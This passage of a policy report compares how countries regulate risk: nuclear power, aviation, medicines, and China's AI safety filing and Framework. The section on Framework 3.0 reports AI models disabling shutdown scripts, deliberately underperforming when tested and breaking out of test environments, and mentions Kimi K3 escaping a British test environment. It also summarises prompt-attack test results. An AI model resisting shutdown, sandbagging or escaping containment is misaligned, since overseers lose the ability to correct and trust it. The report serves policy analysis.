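Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, used these numbers against Vogel. They also argued that the timing does not fit one of his causes, since American presidents had required cost-benefit analysis of new rules at least a decade before 1990 and the EU adopted a similar practice from 2001. In their view, precaution depends on particular crises and the institutions involved in each. Europe became stricter on modified food and climate change, while the United States became stricter on mad cow disease, fine-particle pollution and terrorism. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, had already concluded that the particular risk mattered more than the national regime.

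The random sample is much better evidence about regulation in general than a handful of famous disputes, but its advantage is smaller for catastrophic risk. Hammitt and colleagues gave every risk equal weight, and they classed only one of their 100 risks as global and three under war, security and terrorism. For 12 risks they found no information on either side's rules and recorded a tie. They scored laws as written and left out enforcement. Frontier AI is also a famous risk by now, so it may resemble Vogel's famous cases more than it resembles a typical risk in the sample.

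Hammitt and colleagues concluded that there are "no simple or categorical national styles of regulation", but their data cover only strictness. They normally recorded a tie if one side taxed a pollutant and the other banned it, although this difference in method is what the older books meant by style. A long list of ties is therefore compatible with Vogel's 1986 claim that Britain and America got similar results by different means. Kagan and Axelrad likewise describe methods of drafting, punishing and adjudicating as the part of national law most resistant to convergence. The safest reading is that strictness changes with the danger and the decade, while procedural habits change more slowly.

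### What the theories predict for AI

Most of these authors wrote before frontier AI existed, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Theory | Prediction for AI | Evidence that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Vogel's national styles | Britain gets safety changes through private talks and the United States through statutes and lawsuits, with similar results | Britain comes to rely on fines and formal orders, or one country gets far more dangerous flaws fixed before release |
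| Jasanoff on expertise | Governments given the same test results on a model demand different kinds of proof before they act | Several governments routinely act on one foreign laboratory's report without a review of their own |
| Kagan's adversarial legalism | American courts settle the main disputes over frontier developers' duties, including preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law | A federal agency supervises developers for years under a clear statute with few court challenges |
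| Bradford's three models | When safety conflicts with national priorities, Washington protects the market, Brussels individual rights and Beijing state control | Washington halts a profitable model as a precaution, or Brussels puts catastrophic risk ahead of rights in its enforcement |
| Fragmented authoritarianism and campaigns | Chinese enforcement differs between provinces, rises sharply after a signal from the top and then fades | Inspections and penalties stay steady across provinces and years |
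| *The Politics of Precaution* | The EU has stricter binding rules than Washington, and American states copy some of them | Congress passes a stricter law than the AI Act with support from both parties |
| *The Reality of Precaution* | The stricter side differs between weapons misuse, cyberattack and loss of control, depending on recent crises | One side stays stricter on all three for many years |

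The last two rows conflict. California passed SB 53 while Congress had no comparable statute, which fits Vogel's account of U.S. states acting when the federal government is deadlocked. But a single state law is weak evidence, and SB 53's compute threshold is looser than the EU's.

Bradford's prediction about China is the hardest to refute because it fits opposite decisions. Officials who halt a dangerous model are protecting the state, and officials who release it to keep up with America are serving the state's plans. The account of bargaining and campaigns is easier to refute, and therefore more informative, because anyone with a dated list of penalties could check it.

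Vogel's claim of similar results will also be difficult to test because Britain and the United States mostly examine the same models from the same companies. When British testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it, the fix also applies to the American product. A better comparison would record who prompted each fix and how long the developer took to make it.

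## What do nuclear power, aviation and medicines show?

Nuclear power, aviation and medicines have long records of who found a dangerous flaw, who was told about it and who had to fix it. In several cases, two countries dealt with the same drug, aircraft or type of reactor but divided the duties differently. The best-known cases are mostly disasters, and none is a controlled experiment, but they show how particular ways of dividing duties fail.

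### Two ways to license a reactor

Britain and the United States both make a nuclear plant's operator responsible for its safety, and both have a state body that can refuse or withdraw a licence. They differ in who works out what safety requires. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes detailed technical rules and checks that plants meet them. Under one rule, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) if the reactor loses its cooling water.

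In Britain, the operator of a nuclear plant writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a particular use. Inspectors look for flaws in the argument and can refuse permission for the next stage of work. The operator must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

When British engineers adapted an American design for Sizewell B, which opened in 1995, they fitted four emergency diesel generators instead of two. They also added a hard-wired shutdown system in case the computerised one failed. Accident figures cannot show whether the extra equipment was worth the money, because neither Sizewell B nor its American sister plants have had a serious accident.

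A plant can satisfy every rule and still be dangerous in a way that no rule covers. President Carter's commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, criticised the NRC for equating compliance with safety. Safety cases have a different weakness, because the company chooses what to argue. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that BAE Systems, which wrote the aircraft's safety case, had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because of its 30-year record. The company left more than 40% of the listed hazards open, and the Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser accepted the safety case anyway.

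### Warnings that did not reach the control room

The Soviet state designed, built, ran and inspected its own reactors. On 26 April 1986, Unit 4 at Chernobyl exploded during a test, and the emergency shutdown system probably made the final surge of power worse. Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up for a few seconds.

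Soviet engineers had measured this effect in late 1983, during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, includes a Soviet commission's account of what followed. The chief design engineer told the other plants about the flaw and promised to correct it, but he never did, and the plants never adopted his proposed limits on withdrawing rods.

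Officials were more secretive about an accident in 1975 at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad. They blamed a manufacturing defect, although specialists understood that the reactor's design was the cause. Officials also did not tell the people running similar plants. Chernobyl's operators knew they had to keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but they thought the purpose was to spread the power evenly and did not know that the reactor became unstable with fewer. The equipment that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

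Less than six weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, Soviet engineers announced the main corrections. One was to reset a limit switch so that the full-length control rods always stayed at least 1.2 metres inside the core. The accident killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and a group led by United Nations agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation.

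At a meeting in Vienna that August, the Soviet delegation mainly blamed the operators. Its leader, Valery Legasov, told reporters that the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee their "awkward and silly acts", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet account plausible and didn't correct it until 1992. They then still faulted the operators for changing the test on the spot, but put much more weight on the reactor's design and on a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production.

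This also happens in open societies. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked the company to warn its other customers. It had not done so by March 1979, when much the same sequence of events melted about half the core at Three Mile Island.

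A private company with an independent regulator had thus failed to pass on a warning for 18 months. The accident did much less physical damage than Chernobyl, largely because the American reactor had a strong containment building and Chernobyl's did not. A public American commission described the missed warning within seven months, while the Soviet authorities left important design flaws out of their report to the world.

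### Fukushima and the promoting ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, assessed the tsunami risk itself. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which was prepared for less than 6. Managers asked for more study, and TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about 14 metres cut the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. The evacuation peaked at 160,000 residents, according to the International House of Japan (2026).

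A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and attributed it to "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" (quoted in beSpacific's *Report*). It blamed the organisations and the regulatory system more than any individual's competence. It also found that the Japanese regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power. After the attacks of September 2001, the American regulator, the NRC, ordered plants to prepare for cooling a reactor after a large fire or explosion. The Japanese regulator knew about these measures but did not require them.

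The ministry's double role only partly explains the Fukushima accident. The Onagawa plant had the same regulator, was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres, yet it shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on much higher ground. A careful company can make up for a weak regulator, but the public cannot make sure that a company will be careful.

Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012, and most of its reactors stayed shut for years while it reviewed them. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. The estimate depends on a statistical model of cold weather and prices, but it suggests that a long halt can also cause deaths.

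### Utilities that inspect and insure one another

Nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Teams that include engineers from other utilities visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shows them to the industry's chief executives when they meet. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, takes its title from the utilities' belief that an accident at one plant could close them all.

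Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and senior managers left. Rees argued that INPO's persuasion depended on having the NRC behind it.

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules in those years and some plants changed owners. Both organisations still missed a serious fault at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, down to a thin inner lining.

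The utilities also share one another's liability under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute equally, up to $165.9 million per reactor including a surcharge. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the resulting cap on the industry's liability for one incident:

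$0.5 billion + (95 × $165.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

Congress would decide who pays for damage above the cap. Fukushima's damages have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own round of contributions, leaving at least $42 billion uncovered. Owners would need almost seven years to pay their full contribution for one incident, because each owes at most $24.7 million per reactor a year.

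Supporters argue that victims are assured of compensation without a long court case, since owners must waive most of their legal defences after a severe radioactive release. Critics call the cap a subsidy for the industry. The record supports the claim about compensation for small accidents. After Three Mile Island, insurers had money ready for evacuated families by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has yet required money from the shared second layer.

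The liability cap also weakens deterrence because an owner pays no more than a fixed sum, much as a bankrupt company pays no more than it has. But owners share liability, so each has a financial reason to worry about the others' carelessness.

### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it. It lets Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, do much of the checking on its behalf. Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, a program that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had let MCAS act on data from a single sensor and had removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manual.

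The fullest account of how this got past the FAA is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Much of the evidence comes from Boeing documents. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Four authorised representatives knew about this, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure".

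After the first crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that the fleet would suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless MCAS was fixed. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to such a fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft before the second crash, on 10 March 2019.

| Authority | Grounded the aircraft | Cleared it to fly again |
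|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

China grounded the aircraft first and waited longest to clear it. Caution may explain this, but China was also in a trade war with the United States, where the aircraft was made. The FAA had to act against a national champion, and on 12 March it still saw no basis for a grounding. Other governments' power to ground the aircraft themselves probably stopped it flying sooner. That independence did much less good before the crashes, because China and the EU had both relied heavily on the FAA's certification when they accepted the aircraft.

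Delegation can also be safe. The FAA had used forms of it for decades, and from March 2009 to the end of 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline. When Congress reformed certification in December 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the representatives individually and banned company managers from interfering with them.

### Thalidomide and the cost of caution

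Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany on 1 October 1957. The country did not license medicines nationally, so the drug's manufacturer, Grünenthal, decided whether it was safe. Animal studies had not found a lethal dose, but nobody had tested the drug on pregnant animals, according to BBVA OpenMind. Doctors found that it relieved nausea in pregnancy. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. By then it had caused severe birth defects in more than 2,500 German babies, compared with 17 in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

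The difference was that a reviewer in the United States could refuse the drug. An American company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960 to sell thalidomide. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. EBSCO's *Thalidomide and birth defects* recounts that the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had worked at the FDA for only a month and faced pressure from the company and her own superiors. She kept asking for better data, and each request restarted the 60 days. At West Germany's rate, the United States would have had about 8,000 cases of birth defects from the drug.

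East Germany's central committee of experts also rejected the drug, and there are no known cases of babies born there with thalidomide injuries. A communist state and a capitalist one had both avoided the disaster by having someone outside the company decide before the drug went on sale. Kelsey could block thalidomide without proving it was dangerous, because the company had not shown it to be safe.

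Her refusal did not keep the drug from all American patients, because the company had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, who passed them to about 20,000 people in loosely run trials. Thousands were still taking the pills when the Washington Post broke the story in July 1962, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. Congress then tightened control of trials and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

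Critics soon complained of a "drug lag". William Wardell compared the medicines introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971. He found that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman found that the number of new American drugs fell from about 41 a year before the law to 16 a year after it. He concluded that the law had cost patients more than it had saved them.

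Peltzman's before-and-after comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because drug research was becoming less productive elsewhere too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared America with Britain, where review was lighter, and estimated that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in America anyway, the stricter American system halved the productivity of research. That is still a large reduction, but not every delayed drug was a loss to patients. The FDA never approved the heart drug practolol, which Britain approved in 1970 and largely withdrew five years later because it damaged some patients' eyes.

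The lag later shrank, although the requirement for proof remained. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2012) covers approvals from 2001 to 2010. The FDA's median review took 322 days, compared with 366 at its European counterpart, and about 64% of the drugs that both approved reached America first. Much of the earlier delay had apparently come from a shortage of staff. The deadlines may also have had a drawback, since Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found more later safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline.

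### Which lessons carry over to AI

Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and medicines could learn from repeated, visible failures. They also had largely agreed tests, and the products they regulated changed slowly. AI regulators have little of this, so lessons that depend on any of these conditions may not apply to frontier models.

The case for independent safety checks also applies to AI. In the Japanese and Soviet nuclear industries and at Boeing, the people checking safety answered to somebody who wanted the project to go ahead. An AI company's own testers are in the same position, as are officials in a ministry that is trying to build a national AI champion.

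An AI regulator could also refuse approval for lack of evidence, because a reviewer can see that a developer has not tested for something important even if experts disagree about the ideal test. But the American thalidomide victims took pills that the FDA had never approved for sale, and a review that begins at a model's public release would similarly miss harm done before then.

The need to pass on warnings applies to AI too, but criminals could exploit a published weakness in a model's safeguards. The flaw in Chernobyl's control rods posed no such risk, because nobody could have used it to attack a reactor from a laptop. A confidential channel like INPO's would therefore suit AI better than immediate publication, provided that a regulator can see the reports and set a deadline for the fix.

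The rest of INPO is harder to copy. Most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies and lost little by showing their problems to one another. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and would be revealing trade secrets to rivals. They would also need a regulator like the NRC to back them, or a careless member could ignore its peers, as Peach Bottom did.

Safety cases are partly transferable to AI. They suit a new technology because the regulator does not have to write a complete list of tests in advance. But a reactor's safety case can draw on physics and on years of failure records for pumps and valves, and nothing similar exists for a model that might deceive its developer. Testing alone cannot easily replace that evidence. If a system has a probability p of failing each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p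 ≈ 3/n, so evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. This assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it detects a test.

For the same reason, AI regulators cannot copy the calculation the FAA made after the first 737 MAX crash. FAA analysts could predict 15 more accidents because they had one crash and a record of flights.

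Applying the Price-Anderson model of nuclear liability to AI would not deter catastrophe. Five developers sharing a $16.3 billion cap would owe about $3.3 billion each, and together they would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion loss. A shared fund could still pay victims of smaller accidents quickly.

The MAX also shows why it helps for several governments to be able to halt a product. The lesson applies to AI models that developers keep on their own machines, but not to models whose weights anyone can download. A short halt should be much less disruptive for a hosted model than for an aircraft, because a developer can restore an older version within hours, whereas the MAX took 20 months to return to American service.

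A review as long as the FDA's would be much harder to sustain. The FDA's median is 322 days, while Chinese models trail American ones by only seven months on Epoch AI's index. If only the United States imposed such a long review, American developers could lose their lead during a single one, and the government would come under strong pressure to grant exemptions. The history of the drug lag suggests that the government should hire enough reviewers before making the review compulsory.

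## How does China divide AI safety between party-state and firms?

In China, developers test their own models and the state decides whether the public may use them. The party-state designed this arrangement mainly to control what people read online, and it is much stricter about forbidden content than about catastrophic risk. Officials have published detailed warnings and advice about weapons misuse and loss of control but have imposed few specific duties to address them.

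### The bodies involved

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, though several other bodies share the work. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs, so party leaders can direct it without going through a ministry.

| Body | Part in AI safety |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Runs filing, can order a public service to stop, and guides the main safety documents |
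| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes the industry and tests models through its research institutes |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research and leads on rules for ethics review |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and is preparing safety standards for the whole life of a model |
| TC260, a standards committee | Writes technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework |
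| State-linked laboratories, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory | Study dangerous capabilities and publish tests |
| AI Industry Alliance | Collects voluntary safety commitments from companies |
| Firms | Test, filter and monitor their own models |

The science ministry is involved earliest in a model's development, at the research stage. Since December 2023, organisations doing research in sensitive fields have had to set up their own ethics committees to review their work. Outside experts must also review certain projects, including some highly autonomous decision systems.

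Companies also help write the standards. TC260 brought together 26 research institutes, universities and companies to draft the latest version of its Framework, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary. This gives TC260 access to technical expertise and firms a say in the tests they will have to pass.

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, described the intended division of labour in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on China National Radio's website. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would recheck a sample.

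China has no single counterpart to Britain's testing institute. A network of existing institutions, known as CnAISDA, has represented China in dealings with foreign institutes. In 2025 Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new China-led international organisation would take over that role.

### One chatbot goes through filing

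Under interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued in July 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service needs a security assessment and a filing if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers general-purpose chatbots, however much compute was used to train them.

The company begins by testing its own data and model. TC260 set out the detailed requirements in a technical document in February 2024, and most of them became part of a national standard in November 2025. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, plus one set of questions the chatbot should refuse and another it should answer.

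| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark in the 2024 document |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by staff | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

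The last test keeps companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question about politics. Such a chatbot would be safe from the censor's point of view but of little use, so the company has to include harmless questions about China's political system, history and culture in the test.

The company can run these tests itself or hire an outside laboratory. It then sends the provincial cyberspace office the test results, the test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its data-labelling rules and its user agreement. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the chatbot themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision.

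If the chatbot does badly, officials send the application back. The company can add filters or retrain the model and try again, but it is not allowed to open the service in the meantime. A company that launches without filing risks an order to suspend the service. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the procedure, according to the CAC. Firms that build an app on a model already on the list only need to register the app with their local office.

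The CAC's draft rules of December 2025 would extend this procedure to chatbots that imitate human personalities. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) lists what would trigger an assessment: a launch, a major technical change, one million registered users, 100,000 monthly users, or a possible risk to national security, the public interest or individual rights. The CAC would also review the provider's algorithm filing every year, according to CoinGeek's *China moves to rein in 'anthropomorphic' AI chatbots*. User numbers are a reasonable measure of a chatbot's influence on the public, but they measure danger poorly because a model that can design a pathogen may be dangerous even if only one person misuses it.

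Many uses of generative AI do not require filing. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use it without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Hangzhou company could therefore train a much stronger model and let its own engineers use it for a year without filing it. Services offered only to customers abroad are also exempt. It is less clear whether a company must file a model before publishing its weights, because putting a file online for download may not count as providing a service.

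### What the tests measure

Seventeen of the 31 risks concern breaches of "core socialist values" or discrimination. The breaches of core socialist values include subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. The other 14 risks concern commercial wrongs, individual rights such as privacy and reputation, and inaccurate or unreliable answers. Each of the 17 needs at least 50 test questions and each of the others at least 20.

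TC260 briefly addressed catastrophic risk in its 2024 document. It advised providers to be careful with models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to watch for models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass marks for these risks.

The scoring also works better for content risks than for catastrophic ones. A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for biased or inaccurate answers, but even one set of working instructions for a nerve agent would be too many. A question-and-answer test cannot show what an AI agent will do with access to a computer network. Someone who downloads a model's weights may also be able to train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

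Content controls can still help prevent catastrophe. A company with the filters and staff to block a political phrase across its whole service within hours can use them to block a recipe for a toxin just as quickly. This works only for models that run on the company's own machines.

In July 2026 the industry ministry began work on a new safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that it would cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will address 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing document, so its designers may well have started from the document's list of risks. It should be a tougher test than the filing questions because it will include automated attempts to break the models' safeguards,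 but none of the six headings is about weapons or loss of control.

The most informative test results have come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. The research group Concordia AI reports in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. Against more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

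These results are evidence that a state institute can publish embarrassing findings about Chinese companies. But CAICT tested models that anyone could already download, and as a think tank it cannot halt a model it rates as high risk. It also acknowledged that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones give more weight to frontier risks.

Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, told Chinese state media in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check how strong models' safeguards are.

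### Loss of control in three versions of the Framework

TC260's Framework is the best guide to how official thinking about catastrophe has changed. TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) in September 2024 to promote consensus on AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), this version acknowledged that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. No Chinese framework had explicitly described such a scenario before.

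Version 2.0, from September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, highlighted its proposed countermeasures, including "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations and advice that developers keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. They found its treatment of open-weight models unsatisfying. TC260 warned that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones, but it recommended only stronger assessment for flaws that spread from an open model to the systems built on it.

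By September 2026, TC260 could cite reports of real incidents in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework classes deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions as risks inherent in AI models. In the reports it cites, some models disabled shutdown scripts so that they could keep working, and some deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. Others broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface calls for vigilance about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development, because the technology might advance faster than people's ability to foresee and control it.

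Version 3.0 has an appendix on managing AI agents. According to OhmyNews, the appendix recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, having a person approve high-risk actions, and cancelling the agent's credentials when it is retired. These are practical precautions that an inspector could check, but it is harder to know whether they would contain a model that was trying to get around them.

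Version 3.0 still treats catastrophe as one concern among many. It also lists bias, poor data labelling and disruption of the chip supply by foreign export controls as safety risks. Its statement of principles calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risk but makes innovation and development the first priority.

None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is a benchmark regulators may follow when managing the risks of AI products. A company that ignored it would break no law but might come under pressure from the CAC.

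Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the Framework was aimed mainly at readers in China, although it could be read as diplomacy because TC260 also publishes it in English and presented the first version as a way to carry out China's proposals on global AI governance. Version 2.0 appeared during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meeting a week later, and the first version had led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. This is good evidence that the Framework shapes Chinese standards, but the standards that had taken effect by then concerned the labelling of AI-generated content.

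Chinese institutions also disagree about how urgent loss of control is. Two months after version 2.0 appeared, CAICT called it a "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking gives too little weight to irreversible harm, and it has looked less sound since August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

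### From advice to duties

China already has binding rules that touch on AI, but they are either about public services or very general.

| Instrument | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | 2023 | Binding on public services |
| Security requirements for filing | 2024, national standard from 2025 | Formally recommended, but officials use them in reviews |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Advice |
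| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force from 1 January 2026 | Binding, with general provisions on AI |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy guidance from three government bodies |
| Safety standard for AI agents | In preparation | Mandatory once issued |
| Life-cycle standards and comprehensive AI legislation | Officials announced plans in 2026 | None yet |

The amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. It does not require developers to look for dangerous capabilities. A late draft raised the maximum fine for companies that break the law's security duties to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter| Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties*. That is a small sum for a company the size of Alibaba.

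The guidelines on AI agents, which the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued jointly in May 2026, deal with the subject more directly and list "operational loss of control" as a risk. The agencies ask developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and to leave final decisions to users. The guidelines also cover poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software weaknesses. A developer could satisfy much of this with a stop button and good logs, but these would be of little use if the agent could disable the button.

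The planned national standard may be more exact. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported that China had begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said would be the world's first. How much the standard helps prevent catastrophe will depend on whether it requires tests that give an agent both a reason and an opportunity to escape.

A comprehensive AI law is further off. The government announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative programmes were vaguer. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, but the 14 draft laws it planned to submit to the legislature that year did not include an AI law. The National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) gives the list in translation, which covers subjects such as water, teachers, lawyers and government offices.

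In November, the planning commission repeated that legislation was moving faster. Wang Ruomeng, a commission official, also announced safety standards and ethical rules covering data, computing power and algorithms throughout a model's life. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, describes plans to soften the effect on companies through transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try products under relaxed rules. Developers and operators would have to strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover training and internal use, they will close the largest gap in the filing requirements. Wang gave no date or thresholds.

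Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a high-risk AI technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. His proposal suggests that existing law does not clearly provide this power. Zhou also acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

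### What the firms promise and do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses before release, protect data and be more open about how they manage risk. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies did not specify which capabilities would stop a release.

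A safety framework, as American developers use the term, has to name such capabilities. In December 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had promised to publish one when it signed a set of international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Chinese companies may have internal rules, and may share them with officials, but outsiders cannot hold the companies to unpublished rules.

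Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the most developed Chinese framework in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Companies could adopt it as their own policy, but nothing requires them to.

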